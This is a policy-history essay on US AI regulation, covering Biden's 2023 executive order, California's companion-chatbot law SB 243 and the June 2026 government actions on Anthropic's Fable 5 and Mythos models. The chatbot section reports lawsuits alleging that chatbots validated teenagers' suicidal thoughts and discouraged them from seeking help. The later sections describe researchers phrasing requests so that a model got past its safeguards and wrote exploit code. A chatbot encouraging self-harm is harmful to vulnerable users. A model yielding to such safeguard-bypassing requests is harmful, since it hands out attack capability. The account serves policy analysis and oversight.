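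The commitments were an improvised response to ChatGPT. The White House asked for ideas only after the alarm had begun, and no earlier draft has come to light. Some of the ideas were older. Buchanan said that civil society had originally asked for published reports on a model's testing, sometimes called model cards. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* noted that the promises corresponded with a risk framework published that January by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. But that framework is voluntary, general advice on managing risk for any organisation, so the seven companies' specific promises about their next models still had to be decided.

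### Where the order's provisions came from

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Its strongest provisions rely on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 in response to the Korean War. The act lets a president direct the production and distribution of essential goods for national defence, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*.

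Biden's executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", which roughly means a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour.

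Until Commerce settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication). Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report those clusters. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

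The 10^26 figure appeared in public at least four months before the order. In testimony to Congress in March 2023, Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND and a former Biden official, suggested considering a requirement to track AI hardware, but gave no figure (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). In testimony on June 22, he proposed that companies report large clusters, training runs and models, and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a large training run (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper from July, used the same number as an example. It said developers can work out from their training plans whether a model will cross such a line, but warned that models below the line would become more likely to be dangerous over time.

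In September Matheny's colleague Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, described 10^26 operations as several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system. The order used that number as its main threshold, which was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, as the July promises were.

| Provision of the order | Earlier source | Source older than ChatGPT? | What the order added |
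|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of safety tests | Defense Production Act (1950) for the power; July 2023 commitments for the testing | Power yes, testing promise no | A legal duty to give the government results |
| 10^26-operation threshold | RAND testimony, June 2023 | No | A lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Reports of computing clusters | RAND testimony, March and June 2023 | No | A threshold based on speed and networking |
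| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Yes | Reports when a foreign customer trains a large model |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Existing federal guidance | Yes | A condition on federal research funding |
| Guidelines for managing AI risks | NIST framework, January 2023 | Drafts only | A companion for generative AI, and guidelines for red-teaming |
| Civil-rights principles | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Yes | An instruction to federal agencies |
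| Labelling of AI content | July 2023 commitments | No | Federal guidance on labelling and detection |
| Consultation on models whose weights anyone can download | None known | No | The whole provision |
| National security memorandum on AI | None known | No | The whole provision |

"None known" is a cautious label, because White House staff may have had unpublished drafts. Even so, the order's general powers and principles mostly predate ChatGPT, while the figures and duties aimed at frontier models date from 2023, so the order was a partly prepared and partly improvised response to ChatGPT.

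The July commitments were 101 days old when Biden signed the order, so relative to the order they count as prepared policy. Buchanan said the administration "built on" them, and the testing provisions support this. The companies had promised to test their systems, and the order required developers to report the results. But the White House had said on July 21 that it was already developing an order, and Reed's office led the work on both. The commitments therefore look more like an early draft of the same policy than a proposal kept ready for the right moment.

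### How much RAND wrote

In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded that RAND explain its part in the order. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security. RAND described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule out a contribution by colleagues.

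Cruz's letter is hostile, and much of it is about censorship. Its most testable claim is that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order and the recommendations cover strikingly similar subjects, which makes the report of written drafts easier to believe, but the order is much weaker than what Alstott proposed.

Alstott wanted developers of the largest models to maintain responsible security procedures, whereas the order required them to describe the procedures they had. He also wanted independent assessments of frontier models and the option to hold back unsafe ones. The order only required companies to report test results and gave nobody the power to stop a release. Section 4 of the order also lacks the safe harbour he proposed for companies that share safety problems. On synthetic DNA, Alstott wanted compulsory screening, while the order required agencies to make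 their grant recipients buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework.

Limits on the president's powers probably explain much of this. Buchanan said in 2024 that the government lacked the authority to require more secure AI systems or to make companies publish where their training data came from. If Politico is right, officials started from RAND's drafts and then had to cut the proposals down to what existing law might support.

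### What agencies carried out

Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies, with deadlines between 90 days and a year. In June 2024 Buchanan said the administration had met every deadline so far. This was the White House's assessment of its own work, and many of the tasks were reports or guidelines, which are easier to finish on time than binding rules.

Agencies still did considerable work under the order. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to develop tests, and companies promised it early access to their models. The White House science office published a framework for DNA-synthesis screening in April 2024, and NIST issued its companion guidance for generative AI in July. Biden signed the national security memorandum on October 24, about three months after the deadline for a draft.

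The binding rules took longer. Commerce proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. It used the Defense Production Act to collect information from developers, but did not propose a regular reporting rule until that September. Neither rule was final when Biden left office.

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, 448 days after it was signed (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). An April 2024 RAND paper, quoted in Cruz's letter, had warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws. Congress passed nothing to replace the order.

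### What survived the revocation

Revoking an order does not automatically cancel agencies' actions under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order requiring officials to review all such actions (Federal Register, 2025). NIST's guidance remained available. The AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission that put less weight on safety. NIST has a role again under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which NOTUS describes as voluntary.

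The companies' promises also remained in place, since Trump's revocation did not cover them. It is harder to establish whether the companies kept them. Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

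A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. The 17% is therefore a poor guide to how well the companies protected their weights. Some signatories also largely did not develop models. High scores may overstate the effect of the commitments, because companies get credit for things they might have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies carried them out. Nobody can say with much confidence how far the commitments changed company behaviour.

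The order's most durable element may be its compute threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the phrase used in the order. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Legislators had an alternative in the EU's AI Act, which sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes. The 10^26 figure, which RAND offered as an example in June 2023, thus passed through the order into state laws that Trump could not revoke by executive order.

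### Preparation, presidential will and existing powers

The case that drafting in advance made the order possible rests mainly on section 4. Its compute threshold, reports on computing clusters and checks on cloud customers all had precedents, some recent and some older. Officials who had to invent these measures would have needed more time and might have chosen worse ones.

Yet much of what the order drew on existed before ChatGPT and had achieved little. The Defense Production Act was 72 years old when OpenAI released the chatbot. The January 2021 order on cloud customers, which Trump signed the day before he left office, had still not produced a final rule by October 2023. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights spent months in the White House's approval process under Reed's guidance and came out late, as a statement of principles. The same president and deputy chief of staff produced a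 far more ambitious order within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the main change in between was how much Biden cared about the subject.

There is plenty of evidence that Biden cared about the order. His final review of it, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. Barack Obama also helped draft the policy, according to aides quoted in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Such accounts come from people with an interest in making a president look engaged, but the meetings and deadlines also suggest that he was.

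A federal privacy bill had failed in Congress by the end of 2022, and the Politico profile of Reed suggests that the failure shifted technology policy toward the White House, which could act alone. Biden's determination therefore mattered far more than it would have if the bill had passed.

The executive order could not create new legal authority, so Biden used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to report test results. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that this stretched the act, because collecting test results has little to do with its traditional purpose of boosting the supply of physical goods. The objection is serious, although the order did tie the reports to ensuring that reliable AI was available for national defence. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the question. Without the act, or a similarly broad statute,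 Biden would probably have had to rely on voluntary reports from developers.

The president's desire for an order and his existing powers therefore better explain why one was issued, though drafting by RAND and others helps explain what was in section 4. Even without outside drafts, the White House would very likely have issued something in 2023, perhaps later and with a different threshold.

RAND's proposals are also weaker support than they first appear for the advice to keep policy texts ready in advance. Its known recommendations on frontier models date from March to September 2023, after ChatGPT's release. RAND had time to write them because official interest lasted most of a year. This counts against the premise that a policy window is too short for drafting from scratch, at least when the resulting policy needs only one person's signature.

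Before ChatGPT appeared, there was already a group of people who knew the subject and had worked in government. Matheny served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Buchanan to help develop AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Some critics quoted in the article see a conflict of interest, because both men had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Buchanan was already in government when ChatGPT appeared, and Matheny and Alstott knew from their own time there what an executive order could do.

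## Companion chatbots: laws written after the deaths of users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had talked to for months before his death. Within a year, California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can act as a user's friend, partner or confidant. Legislators wrote most of the law after the lawsuit and in response to it. The law is good evidence against the view that improvised measures arrive too late, although legislators removed several of its strongest provisions before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

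### The two lawsuits

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III of Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had what he treated as a romantic relationship with a character on Character.AI, where users design and talk to invented personalities. According to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she was the first person in the country to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a son's suicide. She agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character Technologies and Google.

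In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over their son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of a related bill. OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the case raised the question of whether a law on companion chatbots should cover assistants too.

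### Writing SB 243

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, about three months after Garcia sued. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), Padilla says the Florida death made the danger evident. Garcia joined him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to his office. Like Biden's staff in 2023, Padilla regretted how slowly government had dealt with social media, saying lawmakers had "missed a window."

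The legislature's records name Padilla himself as the bill's source, with no outside group as sponsor.

The part of SB 243 most clearly borrowed from earlier law is the notice that a chatbot is not human. SB 1001, a 2018 California law, already prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who disclosed the bot clearly and conspicuously was not liable. SB 243 also requires a "clear and conspicuous notification", but it applies to conversations unrelated to sales or elections. The suicide-prevention duties, the reports to the state and the audits in the original bill have no obvious source in earlier California law. SB 243 was therefore a mostly improvised response to the Setzer case.

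New York acted first, in May 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a safety protocol for users who discuss suicide and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It passed as part of the state budget and attracted less attention than California's bills, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. The law is so similar to California's SB 243 that copying seems likely, but SB 243 already contained both duties in April, before Hochul signed. Padilla's staff may have seen an earlier New York draft, or SB 243 may have influenced New York's law.

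### What legislators removed

The California Senate passed SB 243 by 28 to 5 in June 2025, and the Assembly passed it 59 to 1 on September 10. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators in *SB 243* (2025) that the changes "significantly narrow the requirements imposed by the bill". Newsom signed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), on October 13.

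| | April 2025 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging heavy use | Operators must take reasonable steps to stop unpredictable rewards and prompts to use the chatbot more | No rule |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For anyone whom the chatbot might reasonably mislead; every three hours only for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for responding to users, including referral to a crisis service | A protocol for preventing harmful content, including the same referral |
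| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Outside audits | Regular | None |
| Reports to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to a crisis service, and what its protocols are, from July 2027 |
| Exempt products | Customer-service bots | Also some video-game bots, voice assistants and work tools |
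| Lawsuits by injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Same |

Two of the changes made the bill stronger. The protocol now has to address what the chatbot produces as well as what the user says, and there is a new rule on sexual content. But that rule covers only images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. It might not cover written sexual role-play, which was a large part of Garcia's complaint.

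The change to the reports is a loss, because the number of times a chatbot brought up suicide would have been much more informative about the product than the number of times it displayed a hotline. Referrals were also already common. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) argued that reporting would cost companies little because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already directed users in distress to crisis services. Raine's parents sued OpenAI seven weeks later. If referrals were not enough, the law's value depends on its duty to prevent harmful content, but the law does not specify how well a protocol has to work.

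The three-hour reminder also looks arbitrary. The same committee cited an estimate that Character.AI's users spend an average of about two hours a day on the service, which is too little to trigger the reminder.

Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the Raine case while the bill was pending. The publicity may have helped the bill pass, but the final version, dated September 4, left out the audits even though the suit had become public nine days earlier.

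### Criticism from both sides

Several child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support for the bill days before the final votes. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that the bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected, set a harmful precedent for other states and become "an empty gesture". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology laws, objected to the exemptions and the loss of audits.

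Padilla replied that he too would want the strongest possible protections, but that no protection exists until a legislature passes a bill and a governor signs it. Garcia welcomed the law as the first to require companies to protect users who express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. The pediatricians' warning remains valid, because most of the added protections for children apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, and a company that doesn't ask users their age may never find out.

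Technology trade groups made the opposite complaint, arguing that the definition of a companion chatbot was broad enough to include general-purpose assistants, that audits would be expensive, and that private lawsuits would punish trivial faults such as a late reminder. The Assembly committee's staff replied that people do form intense attachments to general-purpose assistants, and that without outside audits companies would be "grading their own homework". The Raine suit strengthened the staff's point about attachment. Legislators kept the broad definition and the right to sue but dropped the audits.

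The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the bill violated the First Amendment because the ban on encouraging heavy use restricted speech even between chatbots and adults, and because nobody could tell what counted as an adequate suicide protocol. Legislators had reason to take these objections seriously, since courts had blocked two earlier California laws on children's internet use. Removing the ban resolved the first objection. The second still applies, although few state interests are stronger than preventing suicide.

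### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, sponsored by Common Sense Media, on February 20, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB1064* (2025). It began as a plan for a state board to sort AI products for children by risk. By September it had become a ban on offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. Bauer-Kahan took the definition of a companion chatbot from New York's new law for uniformity.

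Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, saying that such broad restrictions might lead companies to bar minors from chatbots altogether, when teenagers need to learn to use AI. His reading of the bill is reasonable, because a language model can produce almost anything in some conversation, and a careful company could hardly promise that its chatbot would not foreseeably encourage disordered eating. Opponents pointed out that ordinary advice about weight loss could have that effect on a user whose illness the chatbot knew nothing about. Critics also told Axios (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025) that the rule on factual accuracy would make companies and regulators arbiters of truth. Supporters would answer that a company that cannot rule out foreseeable harm should not offer the product to children. A duty to take reasonable care might have met both sides' concerns, but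 Newsom could only sign the bill or reject it.

Common Sense Media blamed lobbying for the veto of AB 1064. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million, and both reported lobbying on AB 1064, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*, though those totals also cover many other bills. TechNet, one of the largest trade groups, opposed both AB 1064 and the bill Newsom signed, so industry opposition was not decisive by itself.

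The governor's office probably made more difference. In *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, Lima-Strong (2025) reported that the office had been consulted on SB 243's last amendments, according to two people briefed on the talks. Padilla said he and the office had worked together "very collaboratively". Some trade groups then promoted SB 243 as the sensible alternative to AB 1064. Lima-Strong also reported that Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. Instead, signing the milder SB 243 let him act on the deaths while rejecting the stricter AB 1064.

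### The federal response

In September 2025, within a month of the Raine suit, the FTC used an existing power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, to hand over information about the safety of their AI companions. The FTC acted more quickly than any legislature, but an inquiry only collects information, and any new duties would have to come from a later case or rule.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, the month after Raine's father and Garcia testified to Congress. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to verify users' ages and disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on April 30, 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD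 Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), by a vote of 22 to 0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

By early December 2026 the full Senate had not voted on the bill, which will expire in January. Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would instead make companies offer "family accounts" that parents control, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). In June the House passed its own online-safety package by 267 to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*.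 A Senate committee responded in August with four bills of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

The annual defence bill offers one last chance to pass the GUARD Act. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that Hawley and Dick Durbin had got a different measure into the Senate's version, which would let more victims of online child abuse sue platforms. The GUARD Act has had a finished text for over a year and unanimous support in committee, so drafting did not delay it.

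### Copies in other states

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot-safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF (Ambrose 2026). Ambrose complains that many of them simply copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social-media bills. If so, legislators may be applying remedies designed for a different product.

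Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described a group of bills that, like SB 243, combine disclosure with extra rules for children. As in California, those rules depend on what the company knows. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, while Arizona's covered only minors with an account. Safety advocates called this a loophole. In May, Colorado's legislature passed a chatbot bill that Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* attributed to the industry. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that companies were trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. The pediatricians' fear of a weak precedent was therefore reasonable, though the bills may be similar more because the industry helped draft them than because states copied California.

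Campaigners now have draft laws of their own. EPIC, a privacy group, offers states a model law, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which would protect adults as well as children and limit how companies use people's conversations. In California, Padilla returned in 2026 with SB 300, which builds on SB 243 and passed the Senate 38 to 0. He also proposed SB 1119, which includes annual independent audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026). Legislators had dropped audits from SB 243, an improvised bill, so the idea was already available for SB 1119.

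### What starting from scratch cost

Padilla lost very little time by not having a bill ready. California's 2024 session had ended in August, before Garcia sued, so even a finished bill would have had to wait for the next session and go through the same committees. Drafting took at most three of the twelve months between the lawsuit and the signature. New cases also kept the subject in the news, including a Texas family's suit against Character.AI in December 2024 and the Raine suit the following August. Without further cases, legislators might have lost interest sooner.

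The effect on quality is harder to judge. The first draft did not require auditors to be independent or say what the department receiving their reports should do with them. Committee staff noticed both problems in April, and Padilla had fixed them by July. With more time, someone might also have tested whether a reminder every three hours helps, or defined an adequate suicide protocol. But the biggest cuts, including the audits, came from bargaining, and a bill drafted earlier would have faced the same trade groups and governor.

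Preparation might have helped most by getting supporters to agree on a single bill in advance. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan introduced separate bills within about a month of each other, and the child-safety groups that had backed both ended up supporting only the one that Newsom vetoed. If supporters had agreed on one text before October 2024, opponents would at least have had no milder bill to recommend.

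## The June 2026 orders on frontier models

The US government acted on frontier models in the spring of 2026, although no one had been hurt. In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order on voluntary testing, nearly all of it taken from a draft he had declined to sign in May. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce directive was the most clearly improvised government response to an AI incident since 2022.

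### Alarm over Mythos

Anthropic said its Mythos model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and agencies so they could repair their own systems first. OpenAI soon offered a similar model to a similar group.

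Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. On April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On May 5 NIST (2026) announced expanded agreements under which developers let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models, often with the safeguards reduced or removed.

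### From 90 days to 30

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on May 21, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president to warn that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". But others in his coalition, including Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, had urged him days earlier to make testing compulsory.

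Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the full draft of the order. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes small changes of wording and cuts the government's preview of new models from up to 90 days to up to 30, but is otherwise the same. CSIS reads the shorter preview as a compromise between officials worried about security and those closer to the industry.

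Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own computer systems. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws. The testing provisions are in section 3, which gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
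2. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Just Security pointed out that the 30-day period comes before the model's release to the partners, who may then have exclusive access to it indefinitely. News reports often described the period instead as a review before public release.

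Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and the law, which was enough because no company had to take part. Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order left the NSA to set the threshold for a covered model. It did not define "trusted partner" or say what officials should do if they found a model dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added that the order provided no new money, so it was unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse.

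### How much of the Biden design came back

The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110. Neither order let the government stop a release. Biden's order required developers to report their own test results, while Trump's invites them to give government experts the model to test. Trump's approach is legally weaker because it is voluntary, but it could reveal more because the government doesn't have to rely on the company's account.

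Trump's threshold also differs from Biden's because it depends on measured hacking ability instead of training computation. It could therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little computation, but a developer may not know whether a model qualifies until it exists. It covers only cyber risks, not the biological ones in Biden's order.

A closer precedent is a set of voluntary agreements from 2024, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. CAISI extended that arrangement to more companies in May 2026, and Frazier and Rozenshtein say the order largely adds coordination to it. Tech Policy Press observed in May that officials were already assembling a review system without a signed order. The use of trusted partners resembles Glasswing, which Anthropic had devised for itself.

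Trump's order therefore restored the voluntary part of Biden's policy but not the compulsory part. As a response to Mythos, it was partly prepared and partly improvised. Voluntary testing was about two years old, but the classified threshold, the NSA's role and the government's involvement in choosing partners have no known source before April.

### The directive of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 would identify software flaws its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

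Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

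Trump had signed the clause disclaiming compulsory licensing only ten days before the letter. The letter did not breach the clause, which limits only what section 3 of the order authorises, but it can't have reassured anyone who had relied on that clause.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

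Neither ground fits the letter well. A person who uses Fable 5 sends it a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over such access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but found no precedent for such a broad restriction.

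Commerce's best argument may be that access could gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train its own. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that export rules do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

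These powers to impose restrictions existed before the incident, but officials decided whom to restrict, from what and on what terms within three days of the models' release. The directive therefore counts as improvised. In the New Hampshire robocall case, by contrast, Congress had written the prohibition itself in 1991.

The Amazon finding probably did not justify the order. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own specialists did not share the concern behind the order.

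In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) thought Anthropic bore some responsibility. The company had warned in April that the consequences of such a model could be severe for economies and national security, then sold a version of it to the public two months later. Officials who believed the warning had some reason to worry about any weakness in the safeguards.

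### What the shutdown cost

All customers lost access to the models, including Americans, whom the directive did not target. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents for Fable 5, move the work to another model, and identify which foreign employees had used it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

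Allied governments had less warning than they might have expected. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The measure was meant to prevent hacking, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find and fix flaws.

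Some of the disruption continued after the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### GPT-5.6 and the end of the controls

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter allowing a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5.

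OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, the same day, but released it only to a small group whose names it had given the government. The White House had asked it to limit the release to users the government approved, according to Semafor. No statute backed the request, but Commerce had taken a competitor's best product off the market two weeks before, and OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same. The company called the limit a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9 (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

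Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

| Act | Legal basis | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| June 2: Executive Order 14409 | General presidential authority; voluntary for companies | Which models qualify, who is a trusted partner, what follows a bad result |
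| June 12: directive to Anthropic | 2018 export-control act and military-intelligence regulation | The specific danger, and how to regain access |
| June 26: partial return of Mythos 5 | Same export powers | When Fable 5 could return |
| Late June: limits on GPT-5.6 | None; a request | How the government would approve users, and for how long |
| June 30: end of the controls | Same export powers | When Commerce might impose them again |

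### Too unpredictable and too light

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the directive before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk of letting the model spread. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that no other department had reviewed the letter, because the law did not require such a review for letters of this kind.

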